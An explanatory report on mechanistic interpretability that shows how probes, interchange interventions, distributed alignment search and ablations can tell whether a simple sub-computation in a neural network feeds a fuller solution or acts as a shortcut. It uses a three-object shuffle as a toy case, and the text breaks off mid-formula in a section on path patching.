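# How to tell whether a simple sub-computation in a neural network feeds the full solution or replaces it

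## What makes a sub-computation a helper or a shortcut

A neural network is a program whose behaviour depends on a very large set of numbers called parameters. Training adjusts these parameters until the network's outputs fit a set of examples. Nobody writes down the steps the trained network follows, so researchers have to work backwards from the network itself to find them. This field is called mechanistic interpretability.

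A sub-computation is a part of a neural network's processing that computes an identifiable quantity, often one simpler than the task. For example, a network that has to give the final order of some shuffled objects may first compute only whether the number of swaps was even or odd (the parity), and a network that labels photographs of animals may pick out the texture of the coat. Researchers can find a sub-computation without knowing what it contributes to the answer. It is a helper if a later, fuller computation takes its result as an input. It is a shortcut if it determines the answer without that fuller computation, in which case the answer is right only where some regularity in the data holds. A network with the helper and a network with the shortcut can score almost the same on an ordinary test but very differently on other inputs.

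### Layers, activity and probes

Most of the relevant networks are transformers, the design behind current language models. A transformer splits its input into tokens (words, pieces of words, patches of an image) and keeps a list of numbers for each. These numbers, which are the network's internal activity, pass through a stack of layers. Each layer has attention heads, which carry information from one token's position to another's, and small sub-networks called MLPs, which transform the numbers at each position separately.

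The activity after any layer equals the encoded input plus everything that the attention heads and MLPs have added so far (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026, *Understanding AI from the Inside*). A value that an early layer writes can therefore remain available to all later layers, and several components can push towards an answer at the same time because their contributions add up.

To find out whether the activity at some point in a network contains a given quantity, researchers train a probe, a small separate model (usually linear) that predicts the quantity from the activity. If the probe succeeds on new inputs, the quantity is decodable at that point. The probe has to be simple, because a powerful one may compute the quantity itself. Researchers often check for this by training the same kind of probe on random labels and measuring how much worse it does. Barez and colleagues stress that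 even a probe that passes this check shows only that the information is present, and later layers may never use it.

Researchers usually split one pool of examples at random, train on one portion and test on the other, so any regularity in the training portion also holds in the test portion. It may not hold in off-distribution data, which come from a different range or mix of inputs.

### Two causal graphs

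Helpers and shortcuts differ in their causal structure. *How Causal Abstraction Underpins Computational Explanation* (Geiger, Harding and Icard, 2025) uses a standard definition of a causal model as a set of variables with a mechanism for each one. A mechanism is a function that computes a variable's value from the values of certain other variables. The model can be drawn as a graph, with an arrow wherever one variable depends directly on another. Intervening on a variable means overriding its mechanism, holding the variable at a chosen value, and letting the rest of the model run.

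Let x be the input, y the answer, h(x) the simple result, and r(x) the rest of what the task requires. The helper case is

y = g(h(x), r(x))

and the shortcut case is

y = f(h(x)).

Two arrows enter y in the helper graph, one from h and one from r. In the shortcut graph there is only the arrow from h. Upstream nothing need differ at all. The same attention heads can compute the same h from the same input, and a probe will read it off equally well in both networks. What differs lies downstream of h, in whether anything else joins it before the answer comes out. (The function g must really vary with r. If it takes r as an argument and ignores it, the network has a shortcut with an extra wire.)

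A small circuit that Geiger and colleagues use for other purposes illustrates the difference. It has four binary inputs, A1 to A4. B1 is 1 when A1 equals A2, B2 is 1 when A3 equals A4, and the output C is 1 when B1 equals B2. In this circuit B1 is a helper. Suppose someone leaves B1 unchanged but rewires C to copy it. The copy is correct when A3 equals A4, because B2 is then 1 and the original C equals B1, but it is wrong whenever A3 and A4 differ. The rewired circuit is therefore right as often as A3 and A4 match in the data, which could be nearly always or only half the time.

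A trained network has no component labelled B1, so an investigator who claims that the network implements a causal graph needs a map from the network's activity to the graph's variables. Geiger and colleagues require that intervening on the network and then translating the outcome give the same result as translating the intervention and carrying it out on the graph. They build a network of thirteen units that implements the circuit above in this sense, with B1 spread over two hidden units and equal to 1 when those two have the same value. In practice, researchers check the requirement with interchange interventions, which set an internal value in one run to the value it had in another.

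How much freedom the map allows matters a good deal. Their paper also gives a second description of the same circuit, in which D1 is B1 renamed, D2 computes the whole answer from all four inputs in one step, and C copies D2. No arrow runs from D1 to C, so B1 no longer counts as a helper. Yet each description converts into the other without loss, because comparing D1 with D2 recovers B2. Whether B1 helps thus depends on which variables the investigator admits. Barez and colleagues report a more worrying related result by Sutter and colleagues, that a complex enough map can match even a network with random parameters to a causal model of interest. The sensible response seems to be to allow only simple maps onto parts of the network that the investigator can point to, so that the map does not do the computing.

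### A toy case with three objects

Three objects start in the order ABC, and a sequence of moves shuffles them. The task is to give the final order, which is one of six. Two kinds of move are enough to reach all six: swapping the last two objects, and moving the first object to the back. Li, Guo and Andreas (2025) found parity inside some language models trained on shuffles. They note in *(How) Do Language Models Track State?* that this problem reduces to tracking a parity p, which is 0 or 1, and a count modulo 3, k, which is 0, 1 or 2.

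| | k = 0 | k = 1 | k = 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| p = 0 (even) | ABC | BCA | CAB |
| p = 1 (odd) | ACB | BAC | CBA |

A swap flips p and leaves k alone. Moving the first object to the back leaves p alone and changes k by one (modulo 3), up if p is 0 and down if p is 1. For example, ACB has p = 1 and k = 0, so the move gives CBA, where k is 2. Tracking k this way requires the running parity, which is one reason parity might come first.

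Suppose model H computes the parity p, then k, and outputs (p, k), while model S computes p and outputs (p, 0). The final step of H combines the computed p and k, so it has the form g(h, r), with p as h and k as r, and parity is a helper. The final step of S appends a zero to p for every input, so it has the form f(h), and parity is a shortcut.

Suppose an auditor tests both on 1,000 inputs, of which 990 have k = 0, five have k = 1 and five have k = 2. H scores 100% and S scores 99%. S is right on every input with k = 0 and wrong on all the others, so its 99% score depends on the auditor's mix of inputs. If the three values of k were equally common, H would still score 100%, but S would score one third. Random guessing among the six orders would score one sixth, so using the parity only doubles S's accuracy compared with guessing.

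A probe for p would be perfectly accurate on both models and both sets of inputs. Checking the parity of the answers doesn't help either, because S always gets it right.

### Present but unused, exact but different, and voting

A sub-computation can also relate to the answer in other ways, and an investigator who knows only the two graphs above will misclassify these cases as one or the other.

The simplest case is a value that the network holds but never uses. *Causal Abstractions of Neural Networks* (2021) describes a network that adds three numbers i, j and k (k here is not the remainder above). One hidden unit holds i + j, another holds k, and a third holds i + j + k. The output weights on the first two units are zero, so the answer comes from the third unit alone, which gets the full sum directly from the input. A probe would still find i + j and k without error, which could wrongly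 suggest that the network adds i and j first and then adds k.

Probes can mislead in trained networks too. In *Causality ≠ Decodability, and Vice Versa*, Huang and Chang (2025) trained an image transformer to count black shapes, which it did with 100% accuracy. In its final layers, a probe on the image patches that contained a shape recovered the total count more than 90% of the time, but copying the activity of those patches from one image's run into another's left the answer unchanged. In the middle layers, probes recovered the count poorly, yet the same copying could flip the answer. This is one network on one artificial task, with 20 pairs of images for the copying experiments, but it shows that a probe can err in both directions, so a low probe score does not rule out a helper.

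In language models, the unused value can be the correct answer. *Attention Deficits in Language Models* (2026) found that when a model named the wrong candidate in a test with competing variables, a probe on the final layer still picked the right one with an accuracy of 0.739, 37 times chance. *Decodability is Not Causality* (2026) splits a model's activity into many separate features and compares those that a probe relies on with those that the model's own output is sensitive to. Removing features that were in both groups flipped the output far more often than removing the same number that only the probe relied on. Many of these probe-only features appear to be readouts, with little influence on what the model does.

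A network may also solve the task exactly by a method the investigator did not expect. For example, *Sequential Group Composition* (Marchetti, Kunin and colleagues, 2026) describes several ways to combine a long sequence of any moves like those in the toy case. A recurrent network, which reads its input one item at a time, can combine n moves in n steps. A deep network can combine neighbouring pairs, then pairs of pairs, in about log n layers. A two-layer network can combine the whole sequence at once, but needs a width that grows exponentially with n. All of these methods can be right on every sequence of the given length, so an investigator who expected the step-by-step method and found the pairwise one would have no grounds for calling it a shortcut.

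Two exact methods can differ at the level of individual neurons but be the same algorithm at a more abstract level. Networks trained on clock arithmetic (8 + 6 = 2 on a twelve-hour dial) learn at least two algorithms, called the Clock and the Pizza (*The Clock and the Pizza*, 2023), and they often run several imperfect copies of the Pizza in parallel. *Uncovering a Universal Abstract Algorithm for Modular Addition in Neural Networks* (2025) found that both kinds of network carry out an approximate version of the Chinese remainder theorem, a classical way of determining a number from partial information about its remainders.

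A simple rule and a full computation can also be combined by voting. Contributions to a transformer's activity add up, so both can add to the scores of possible answers, and the model outputs the answer with the highest total. In Model V, another version of the toy case, a quick rule adds 2 points to (p, 0) and a full computation adds 3 points to (p, k). V is right on every input, so it behaves exactly like H. If the 2 and the 3 were swapped, it would always output (p, 0), exactly like S. V's structure differs from both H's and S's because both routes always reach the output, and a modest change in the weights would turn one behaviour into the other.

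Clear cases of voting in trained models are harder to find. The nearest is an attention head in BERT, an early language model, studied in *The Heuristic Core* (Bhaskar, Friedman and Chen, 2024). The model had to judge whether one sentence follows from another. Shared words are a good guide to this in ordinary data but a bad one in sentences built to mislead ("The doctor advised the president" does not imply that the president advised the doctor). Removing head 11 of layer 8 lowered accuracy on ordinary data from 83.3% to 81.0% and raised it on four kinds of misleading sentence by between 0.7 and 4.6 points. This is what we would expect if the head had been voting according to a crude rule. But the gains are small, and removing several other heads that the paper had linked to the same crude rules had the opposite effect, as it would if they were helpers.

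### Two meanings of "shortcut"

A shortcut leaves out something the task requires, so the word has no meaning until someone specifies those requirements. Geirhos, Jacobsen and colleagues (2020), in *Shortcut Learning in Deep Neural Networks*, call the decision rule that meets them the intended solution, and identify it by narrowing down the set of possible rules. Only some rules fit the training data, and fewer also do well on a test set from the same source. The remaining rules include shortcuts, which fail when the data change, and the intended solution, which keeps working.

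Geirhos and colleagues use pictures of stars and moons as a demonstration. In the training pictures, stars always appeared at the top right or bottom left, and moons at the top left or bottom right. At least three rules could tell them apart: shape, the number of white pixels (moons are smaller), or location. A simple three-layer network learned location. It did well on new pictures with the same arrangement, but did no better than chance when location no longer predicted the shape. People expect the network to use shape, but nothing in the training pictures marked that as the right rule. Geirhos and colleagues concede that the intended solution is "in the eye of the beholder".

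Location is irrelevant to recognising a star, but the simple result in a shortcut is often something the intended solution would use too. Image networks tend to classify by surface texture, and will label a cat an elephant if its outline is filled with elephant skin. Texture is a good clue to what an animal is, but as Geirhos and colleagues put it, the network treats one attribute as the whole definition and leaves out others such as shape. In the notation above, the network passes a sound h through an f when the task requires a g.

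"Shortcut" also has a second meaning, which is easy to confuse with the first because it comes from research on the same kinds of tasks, including parity. *Transformers Learn Shortcuts to Automata* (Liu, Ash and colleagues, 2022) studies machines that update an internal state with each symbol they read. Reproducing T updates one after another takes a depth of T. A shortcut, in this paper, is a network that gives the same states at a depth that grows more slowly than T. By definition it is correct on every sequence of the given length, so in this report's terms it is an exact alternative algorithm. The paper proves that such networks always exist with depth proportional to log T. For parity, a single layer is enough, because attention can count the ones in the sequence and the MLP can compute whether the count is odd.

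The two senses overlap, as Liu and colleagues point out. In their experiments, shallow transformers reached more than 99% accuracy on sequences of 100 symbols for every finite machine they tested. But a network that finds parity by counting has to learn whether each count is odd or even, and counts such as 10 or 90 are rare when it is trained on sequences in which half the symbols are ones. Accuracy did fall as the proportion of ones in the test sequences moved away from half. Counting is an exact algorithm for parity, but the trained network implements it only for the counts that were common in training, so what it has learned is a shortcut in Geirhos's sense. From here on, "shortcut" has only that sense.

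### Who names the intended solution

In practice, the investigator, the developer or whoever will rely on the model decides whether a sub-computation is a helper or a shortcut, and they do not all apply the same standard. Bell and Wang (2024), in *The pragmatic frames of spurious correlations in machine learning*, read 287 machine-learning papers to see why researchers object to correlations that models learn. The reasons included that the correlation would not hold on new data (44% of papers), was irrelevant to the task (36%), was harmful (28%), or was not one a human would use (18%). Some papers gave more than one reason. Only 4% used the textbook criterion, that the correlation is not causal.

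The standards often agree. For example, one model that read chest X-rays for pneumonia fails all of them because it had learned to recognise a metal token that technicians place on the patient. But the standards can conflict. Bell and Wang mention that bright nights coincide with large tides because both follow the phase of the moon. A model that predicts tides from moonlight uses a relation that is not causal but will still hold next year. Whether this is a shortcut depends on whether the goal is reliable prediction or a model of what causes tides.

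In the toy case, given a settled choice of variables, k never affects S's output, whatever the task. But whether k was needed does depend on the task. If the task is only to tell whether the number of swaps is odd, the first half of S's answer is a complete solution. S is also a complete solution if every input is guaranteed to have k = 0, since it is then right on everything the task covers. If the task is to find the final order of any shuffle, S is a shortcut, even if no input in the audit exposes it.

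## Swapping internal values between inputs

To learn whether a network uses an internal value, researchers change the value and see what happens to the answer. An interchange intervention replaces it with the corresponding value from the network's run on a different input. The replacement is then at least a value that the network produces, whereas an arbitrary number may be one that later layers never received in training.

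### One swap, step by step

Mueller, Geiger and many co-authors built a benchmark for methods that locate values inside language models, and one of its tasks is adding two-digit numbers. Mueller, Geiger and colleagues (2025), in *MIB*, ask whether models carry the one, as schoolchildren do. The carry is a candidate helper, because the leading digits of the sum depend on it and on the tens digits of both numbers. A single swap goes like this:

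1. Choose a base, 17 + 25, and a source, 30 + 47. The carry is 1 in the base (7 + 5 = 12) and 0 in the source (0 + 7 = 7).
2. Run the network on the source and record the activity that supposedly holds the carry.
3. Run the network on the base. At the same point, overwrite the activity with the recorded version, then let the run continue.
4. Make the same swap in the hypothesised algorithm. With a carry of 0, 17 + 25 comes to 32.
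5. Compare the two answers. If the network also gives 32, the swap supports the hypothesis.

The answer 32 is wrong for both sums, which are 42 and 77, so the network is very unlikely to have produced it by ignoring the swap or copying the source's answer.

Researchers repeat this for many pairs of inputs. Let M(b | v ← v(s)) be the network's answer on base b when the internal value v is set to what it was on source s. Let A(b | z ← z(s)) be the algorithm's answer when its matching variable z gets the same treatment. Over N pairs, the interchange intervention accuracy (IIA) is

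IIA = (1/N) Σ 1[ M(b | v ← v(s)) = A(b | z ← z(s)) ]

where 1[...] is 1 if the two answers are equal and 0 if they differ. If every base serves as its own source, the swaps change nothing and the IIA is just ordinary accuracy, as Geiger, Ibeling and colleagues (2023), in *Causal Abstraction*, point out. They also work through a task with four objects of three possible shapes. It has only 81 inputs, but 6,561 pairs of base and source, and 531,441 combinations if two variables take their values from two different sources. For anything larger, researchers have to sample, and the score then depends on which pairs they sample.

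Muratore and Mathis (2026), in *Programmable Semantic Interventions*, observe that the formula uses only the algorithm's answers, not its variables or the arrows between them. Two different algorithms therefore get the same score if they give the same answers on the sampled swaps, as a helper and a shortcut easily can.

### The toy case under swaps

In the toy case of three shuffled objects, model H outputs the parity p and the count k, while model S outputs p and a constant zero. Take a base with (p, k) = (0, 1), which is the order BCA, and a source with (1, 2), which is CBA. The investigator swaps the final parity, after H has worked out k. (Earlier parities feed into k, so swapping one of those could change k too.)

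After the swap, H combines the source's parity with the base's count and outputs (1, 1), or BAC. S's output on the base changes from (0, 0) to (1, 0), or ACB.

Both answers changed, as they would for any pair of inputs with different parities. Measuring only whether the swap changed the output, or by how much, shows that the model uses parity. This rules out an unused copy, but it doesn't distinguish a helper from a shortcut.

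H's new answer still contains the base's k, whereas S's new answer is just the answer S gives on the source. In the notation of the previous section, the effect of h on y depends on r when y = g(h, r), but not when y = f(h).

If the base has k = 0, both models answer (1, 0) after the swap, whatever the source's k. So S agrees with the helper account on exactly those swaps whose base has k = 0. These make up 99% of swaps on the auditor's 1,000 inputs, and one third on inputs where the three values of k are equally common.

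| | Skewed inputs (99% have k = 0) | Balanced inputs |
|---|---|---|
| H, scored against the helper account | 100% | 100% |
| H, scored against the shortcut account | 99% | 33% |
| S, scored against the helper account | 99% | 33% |
| S, scored against the shortcut account | 100% | 100% |

An investigator who tested only the helper account on the skewed inputs would find that S scored 99%, and might attribute the missing 1% to noise. Even that 1% would disappear under the common practice of discarding every pair in which the model gets the base or the source wrong. Mueller and his co-authors do this, and it is reasonable if the aim is to explain how a model succeeds. With S, however, it would remove every input with k = 1 or k = 2, and S would score 100% as a model with a helper.

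The investigator therefore has to choose bases on which the two accounts conflict, here k = 1 or k = 2. S already gets these wrong before any swap, so an ordinary test would expose it too. The swap also tests whether the network uses the parity value. Suppose a third network computed the whole answer by some other method and stored the parity without using it. It would pass the ordinary test on every input, but after the swap it would still answer BCA. It would also match the helper account whenever the base and source had the same parity, which happens in about half of random pairs. An IIA of 50% is therefore no evidence that a network uses a two-valued variable like this one.

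The investigator also needs to swap the remainder separately. If the investigator sets k to the source's value of 2 and leaves the parity alone, H should answer (0, 2), or CAB. S has no internal value that could produce this, so it still answers (0, 0). For this swap, the source rather than the base must have k = 1 or k = 2. If 99% of the sources have k = 0, S also matches the helper account in 99% of these swaps. The parity swap alone would show that something else in the base affects H's answer, but not that the investigator had found where H stores it.

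A swap can also copy too much. If the recorded activity holds k as well as p, after the swap H gives the source's own answer, (1, 2). Parity then seems to determine the answer by itself, and the investigator may mistake a helper for a shortcut. One precaution is to vary which quantities the base and source share, as Li and colleagues do when they compare swaps between inputs of equal parity with swaps between inputs of opposite parity.

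Even together, the two swaps cannot distinguish Model V, in which a full computation outweighs a quick rule, from H. Finding the quick rule would require an intervention that removes the full computation or its route to the output.

### Finding a value spread over many neurons

To copy the parity and nothing else, the investigator has to know where the network keeps it. Early studies looked for a group of neurons for each variable. Geiger, Wu and colleagues (2023), in *Finding Alignments Between Interpretable Causal Variables and Distributed Neural Representations*, show how this can go wrong with a tiny network that computes "x1 and x2", where each input is 0 or 1. Its two hidden units are (to two decimals)

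h1 = 0.94 x1 − 0.34 x2

h2 = 0.34 x1 + 0.94 x2

and it answers "true" if h1 + h2 is more than 1.8. Only the input (1, 1) gets there, with a sum of 1.88.

Suppose an investigator guesses that h1 holds x1 and h2 holds x2. With base (0, 1) and source (1, 1), swapping x1 in the algorithm makes both inputs 1, so the output should be "true". But in the network, h1 from the source is 0.60 and h2 from the base is 0.94. Their sum is 1.54, and the network outputs "false". The swap fails even though the network is correct on every input.

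The problem is the choice of units. The pair (h1, h2) is (x1, x2) rotated by 20 degrees. If the investigator undoes the rotation, swaps the first coordinate and reapplies the rotation, the sum is 1.88 and the answer is "true". The network stores the two values separately, but along directions that combine its neurons.

In a large network nobody knows the right rotation in advance. Distributed alignment search (DAS), the method that the same paper introduces, learns it. If a_b and a_s are the lists of activity at some point in the base run and the source run, the swap produces

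a_new = (I − P) a_b + P a_s

Here P picks out the part of the activity that lies along a few chosen directions, and I − P keeps everything else from the base. The directions start random, and gradient descent adjusts them to bring the network's answer after the swap closer to the algorithm's answer on the training pairs. The network's parameters stay fixed. The researchers then measure the IIA on pairs they did not use for training.

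Since the search is trained on pairs of inputs, badly chosen pairs can lead to the wrong directions. If DAS were trained to find parity in model H using only inputs with k = 0, training would not penalize including k in the chosen directions, because replacing one zero with another does no harm. The resulting swap could copy k along with parity and still score perfectly on inputs like those used in training.

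A network can get a perfect score on new pairs without having computed the hypothesised variable. The 2023 paper trained a small network on the same task as the circuit in the previous section, deciding whether two pairs of objects are both matched or both mismatched, and found directions for both intermediate comparisons with an IIA of 100%. It got 100% again with a language model that judged whether one sentence follows from another when they differ in a single word, such as "dog" and "mammal". The hypothesised variable was whether the first word entails the second. But the directions that DAS found could be split into two parts, each of which held the identity of one word. Swapping both words also swaps the relation between them, so the perfect score did not show that the model had computed the relation by that point. The directions in the equality network could not be split this way,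 and that network seems to have stored the comparisons themselves.

### The price-range study

The first large language model studied this way was Alpaca, a 7-billion-parameter model from 2023, now well out of date. In *Interpretability at Scale*, Wu, Geiger and colleagues (2023) told it to say yes if an item's cost was between two given amounts and no otherwise. With a range of $1.30 to $8.55, for example, the answer is yes for $3.50 and no for $9.50. Alpaca was right 85% of the time.

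The study compared four algorithms that each solve the task perfectly. It searched for their variables with a version of DAS that also learns how many directions each variable needs. As a baseline, it made the same swaps along random directions.

| Algorithm | Value swapped | Highest IIA | Random directions (about) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Left boundary | Whether the price is above the lower limit | 0.90 | 0.50 |
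| Left and right boundary | Whether it is above the lower limit, and whether it is below the upper one | 0.86 | 0.50 |
| Mid-point distance | The middle of the range | 0.70 | 0.60 |
| Bracket identity | The range itself | 0.72 | 0.60 |

The two boundary algorithms scored at least as high as Alpaca's own accuracy of 0.85. The IIA can exceed the accuracy because a swap sometimes leads the model to a correct answer it would otherwise have missed. The mid-point algorithm scored 0.70, which is only about 40% of the way from the random baseline to 0.85.

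The left-boundary algorithm has the form of a helper. One comparison gives h, the other gives r, and the answer is yes only if both hold. But the study's four candidates are all full computations, so ranking them shows which fits best but does not directly test a shortcut. A shortcut that ignored the upper limit would disagree with the left-boundary algorithm only on bases whose price was above that limit, so the two would get identical scores on all other bases.

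Several checks make the positive result more convincing. Directions found with a range of $5.49 to $8.49 worked equally well for $2.51 to $5.51, with an IIA of about 0.95. The score was still 0.83 when the researchers put irrelevant text before the instruction, or asked for "True" and "False" instead of yes and no. On 1,000 inputs that Alpaca got wrong, the score was 0.71, with a similar pattern across layers and positions. Alpaca's errors therefore seem to come from carrying out the same procedure imperfectly, whereas a model like S makes errors because it has no procedure for the remainder.

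The most useful check used a network with random parameters, which could not do the task. The search still found directions with an IIA of up to 69%, slightly above the 66% from always giving the most frequent answer. These directions scored 0% on the changed ranges, texts and answer words. A flexible search can find a match by chance, so a score from a single set-up deserves some suspicion. Wu and colleagues acknowledge that a failed search is also weak evidence, because the network may hold the value in a form the search does not cover, or use an algorithm nobody has proposed.

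*Internal Causal Mechanisms Robustly Predict Language Model Out-of-Distribution Behaviors* (Huang, Tao and colleagues, 2025) later used swaps to predict errors. Suppose the price appears in lira instead of dollars. The method takes the internal value from the run on this unfamiliar input and inserts it into runs on many inputs that the model handles correctly. If the answers follow the inserted value, the model has probably computed it properly, and its answer to the unfamiliar input is more likely to be right. Across five tasks, this beat earlier methods by 13.84% on average on a standard measure of how well a method ranks right answers above wrong ones. The result suggests that finding the intermediate value in use on a new input is evidence that the model can handle that input, beyond the evidence from the model's confidence.

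### Choosing pairs that conflict in practice

Later work has paid more attention to which inputs are paired for a swap. Muratore and Mathis give an example with multiple-choice questions. In the base question, the options are labeled X, C, P and A, and the second is correct. In the source question, they are labeled K, B, Q and D, and the fourth is correct. If the swapped activity holds the position of the correct option, the model should now answer A, the fourth label in the base. If it holds the label itself, the model should answer D. If both questions used the usual labels A to D, the model should answer D in either case, so the swap couldn't distinguish the two possibilities.

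For this reason, the benchmark by Mueller and colleagues includes pairs that change both the position and the labels. In the 8-billion-parameter language model Llama 3.1, DAS reached an IIA of 91% for the position and 100% for the label, each in its best layer. The position seems to be a helper there, since its effect on the answer depends on the labels in the base input.

Another part of the benchmark uses facts about cities. Swapping the activity that holds a city's country should change the answer to a question about its country, but not the answer to a question about its language. Only half of the base prompts ask about the swapped attribute, so a swap that always changes the answer scores badly. DAS scored between 64% and 85% in its best layers, depending on the attribute and the model. Swapping the entire activity at a position, which copies all the attributes at once, never scored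 above 62%.

DAS did much worse on the carry. It reached 65% at best in Llama 3.1 and scored at chance in the smaller Gemma 2. Mueller and colleagues suggest that these models may have no carry variable, or may store it in a form that linear directions don't capture. I would not have predicted this from the schoolbook method, and it is a reason not to assume that a model needs the same intermediate values as a person.

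More flexible maps can raise such scores. *Findings of the BlackboxNLP 2025 Shared Task* (Arad, Belinkov and colleagues, 2025) describes a competition built on the benchmark, in which the one team that worked on locating variables made significant gains, partly with non-linear maps. Muratore and Mathis use only linear maps because a match found through a non-linear map is weaker evidence. Their method does not need a complete algorithm; instead, the investigator lists the possible answers and states which one a swap should produce. It performs about as well as DAS given the same amount of data. The investigator must still state a rule that would distinguish a helper from a shortcut.

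### What it takes to implement an algorithm

All of this assumes that a network runs the algorithm if it gives the right answers under swaps. An older, less demanding view in philosophy is that a system runs an algorithm if some mapping pairs its states with the algorithm's states, step by step. Hilary Putnam and John Searle objected that this condition is far too easy to meet, because with enough freedom in the mapping, almost any object would count as running almost any program. David Chalmers replied that the system must also have parts that correspond to the algorithm's parts and affect one another in the same way.

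Geiger and colleagues develop this reply in their paper on computational explanation, the source of the four-input circuit. They argue that explaining why a system gave an answer partly means knowing what it would have done if things had been different. A record of the states it actually went through does not show this. For example, someone who only matched states on inputs with k = 0 could conclude that S uses H's algorithm. They therefore also require agreement under interventions.

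The result by Sutter and colleagues on complex maps is an objection even to this stricter test. Geiger and colleagues accept the result. They are willing to say that such a network implements the algorithm in a minimal sense, because the map lets an investigator control the network's answers, but they say this claim may not explain much. A good explanation should also predict what happens on new inputs. For example, a child who uses a general method to compare pairs of shapes and pairs of faces should also be able to compare pairs of arrows. Failure would suggest that the first test did not measure the intended competence.

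Strictly speaking, a network that follows an algorithm on all inputs but one implements a different algorithm, which includes the exception. Geiger and colleagues allow that the simpler, slightly inaccurate description may still be the better explanation. This doesn't justify preferring the helper account of S, which scores 99% on the skewed inputs, and treating the ten bases in 1,000 it gets wrong as slips. The shortcut account, "compute the parity and append a zero", is even simpler and matches S without exceptions on any mix of inputs.

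## Removing a sub-computation or blocking its routes

An ablation removes the information that a component or route carries about the current input, so that researchers can measure how much worse the network does without it. Ablating a sub-computation is the most obvious way to check whether a network depends on it, but this harms the network whether the sub-computation feeds the full solution (a helper) or replaces it (a shortcut). To tell a helper from a shortcut, researchers have to remove the later computation that only a network with a helper has, or block the route that leads to it.

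### Kinds of ablation

Later layers have to receive some input, so removing a component means replacing its output with something else. The choice of replacement determines what the ablation measures.

| Ablation | Replacement | What it measures |
|---|---|---|
| Zero | Zeros | Performance when the component adds nothing |
| Mean | The component's average over many inputs | Performance when its contribution is typical but ignores the input |
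| Resampling | Its value on another input, drawn at random | Performance when its contribution belongs to an unrelated input |
| Counterfactual | Its value on a matched input that lacks one detail | Performance without that detail |
| Optimal | The constant that does the least damage | The best the rest of the network can do without the information |

Li and Janson (2024), in *Optimal ablation for interpretability*, introduce the last of these because an ablation can do damage in two ways. It deletes information about the input, which is what researchers want to measure. But the replacement may also carry false information, so that later layers treat the input as a different one, or as a mixture that never occurred in training. Li and Janson call this spoofing. To minimise it, they hold a component at the value

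a* = argmin_a E[ L( M(x; a), M(x) ) ]

where M(x) is the intact network's output on input x, M(x; a) is its output with the component held at a, and L measures how far apart they are. No other replacement that is independent of the input does less damage on average. Any further damage from zero, mean or resampling ablation therefore comes from spoofing.

The test case was GPT-2 small, a language model from 2019, completing sentences such as "When Mary and John went to the store, Mary gave the apple to" with the right name. For the median component, optimal ablation did 11% as much damage as zero ablation, 18% as much as resampling and 33% as much as mean ablation. Most of the damage the older methods measured here apparently came from a bad replacement.

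### The toy case under ablation

Suppose the investigator replaces the final parity in the toy case with a random one. H, which outputs (p, k), is then right half the time. S, which outputs (p, 0), is right only when the random parity is correct and k is 0. On the skewed inputs, where 99% have k = 0, S is right 49.5% of the time, and the half-point difference is too small to decide between H and S. The gap is wider on balanced inputs, but only because S was already wrong on two thirds of them. The ablation halves the accuracy of both models on both sets of inputs.

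Holding k at 0 and leaving the parity alone is more informative.

| | Skewed inputs | Balanced inputs |
|---|---|---|
| H, intact | 100% | 100% |
| H, parity randomised | 50% | 50% |
| H, k held at 0 | 99% | 33% |
| S, intact | 99% | 33% |
| S, parity randomised | 49.5% | 17% |
| S, k held at 0 | 99% | 33% |

Holding k at 0 turns H into S. H's score then drops by one point on the skewed inputs and by 67 points on the balanced ones. S's score doesn't change on either, because S has no k. The investigator should therefore ablate the later computation, using inputs that need it.

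The result depends on the kind of ablation here too. On the skewed inputs, zero is also the optimal constant, since it is nearly always the right remainder. On the balanced inputs, the mean of k is 1, a specific remainder that is wrong two times out of three. H scores 98% on the skewed inputs if the investigator resamples k from the skewed set, but only 33% if the replacements come from the balanced set. That drop shows that H uses k, but not that solving the skewed inputs requires it, since a constant zero would have been right for 99% of them.

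Model V, in which a full computation outweighs a quick rule, behaved like H under swaps, but ablation distinguishes them. Removing the full computation's points from V leaves the quick rule to determine the answer, (p, 0), and V then scores 99% on the skewed inputs and 33% on the balanced ones. Removing the quick rule from V instead changes no answers. Removing the final step of H leaves nothing to select an answer, so its output is a guess and it scores 17%.

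When k is 0, either of V's routes is enough alone, so removing them one at a time makes neither seem to matter. Heimersheim and Nanda (2024), in *How to use and interpret activation patching*, compare this to an OR gate, and compare components that must all work to an AND gate. Removing one component from an intact run tests whether it is necessary, which finds both inputs of an AND gate but neither input of an OR gate. For an OR gate, they recommend starting from a run on an altered input, restoring one component's original value, and checking whether that is sufficient to bring back the original answer.

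### Direct and indirect effects

Removing a component changes the output in two ways: through whatever it sends straight to the output, and through the later components that use it. McGrath, Rahtz and colleagues (2023), in *The Hydra Effect*, define the two effects separately. Let z be a component's normal value on some input and z′ its replacement. Let m be the normal values of everything downstream, and m′ their values after the replacement. If Y is the score of the answer, then

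total effect = Y(z′, m′) − Y(z, m)

direct effect = Y(z′, m) − Y(z, m)

indirect effect = Y(z, m′) − Y(z, m)

The researcher measures the direct effect by replacing the component but resetting everything downstream to normal, and the indirect effect by resetting the component but keeping the downstream changes.

A short sequence in the toy case shows the difference. Swapping the last two objects turns ABC into ACB, and moving the first object to the back then gives CBA, which has p = 1 and k = 2. In H, the parity after the swap affects both the parity in the final answer and whether the second move raises or lowers k. Suppose the investigator changes the parity after the swap from 1 to 0.

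| Routes that carry the changed parity | H's answer | S's answer |
|---|---|---|
| None | (1, 2), CBA | (1, 0), ACB |
| Both | (0, 1), BCA | (0, 0), ABC |
| Only the one to the final answer | (0, 2), CAB | (0, 0), ABC |
| Only the one to k | (1, 1), BAC | (1, 0), ACB |

The last row shows that parity feeds a later computation in H but not in S. The second row is less direct evidence, because both models change their answer there.

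To tell a helper from a shortcut, the investigator has to find out whether the component that receives the simple result also takes in the rest of what the task requires. Knowing whether the effect is direct or indirect is not enough. A shortcut's effect can be wholly indirect if its result passes through several layers that merely copy it, and a direct effect can occur without a shortcut, because H also needs the parity for the first half of its answer.

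### Patching one route at a time

In a transformer, isolating a route takes several runs. *Interpretability in the Wild* (2022) introduced a procedure called path patching to measure how one attention head, the sender, affects a later component, the receiver:

1. Run the network on the original input and on an altered one, and record the attention heads' values.
2. Run it on the original input again, with the sender set to its value from the altered input and every other head frozen at its original value. Record what the receiver now gets.
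3. Run it on the original input a last time, changing only the receiver to match that record.

The change in the final output is the sender's effect through the receiver, excluding routes through other heads in between. The MLPs can change in the second run, so routes through them stay open.

Goldowsky-Dill, MacLeod and colleagues (2023), in *Localizing Model Behavior with Path Patching*, extend this to any set of routes. Take a network with two layers, f0 and f1, each of which adds its result to the running total:

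G(x) = f1( f0(x) + x ) + f0(x) + x

The input x occurs four times, once for each route to the output. Giving each occurrence its own copy yields

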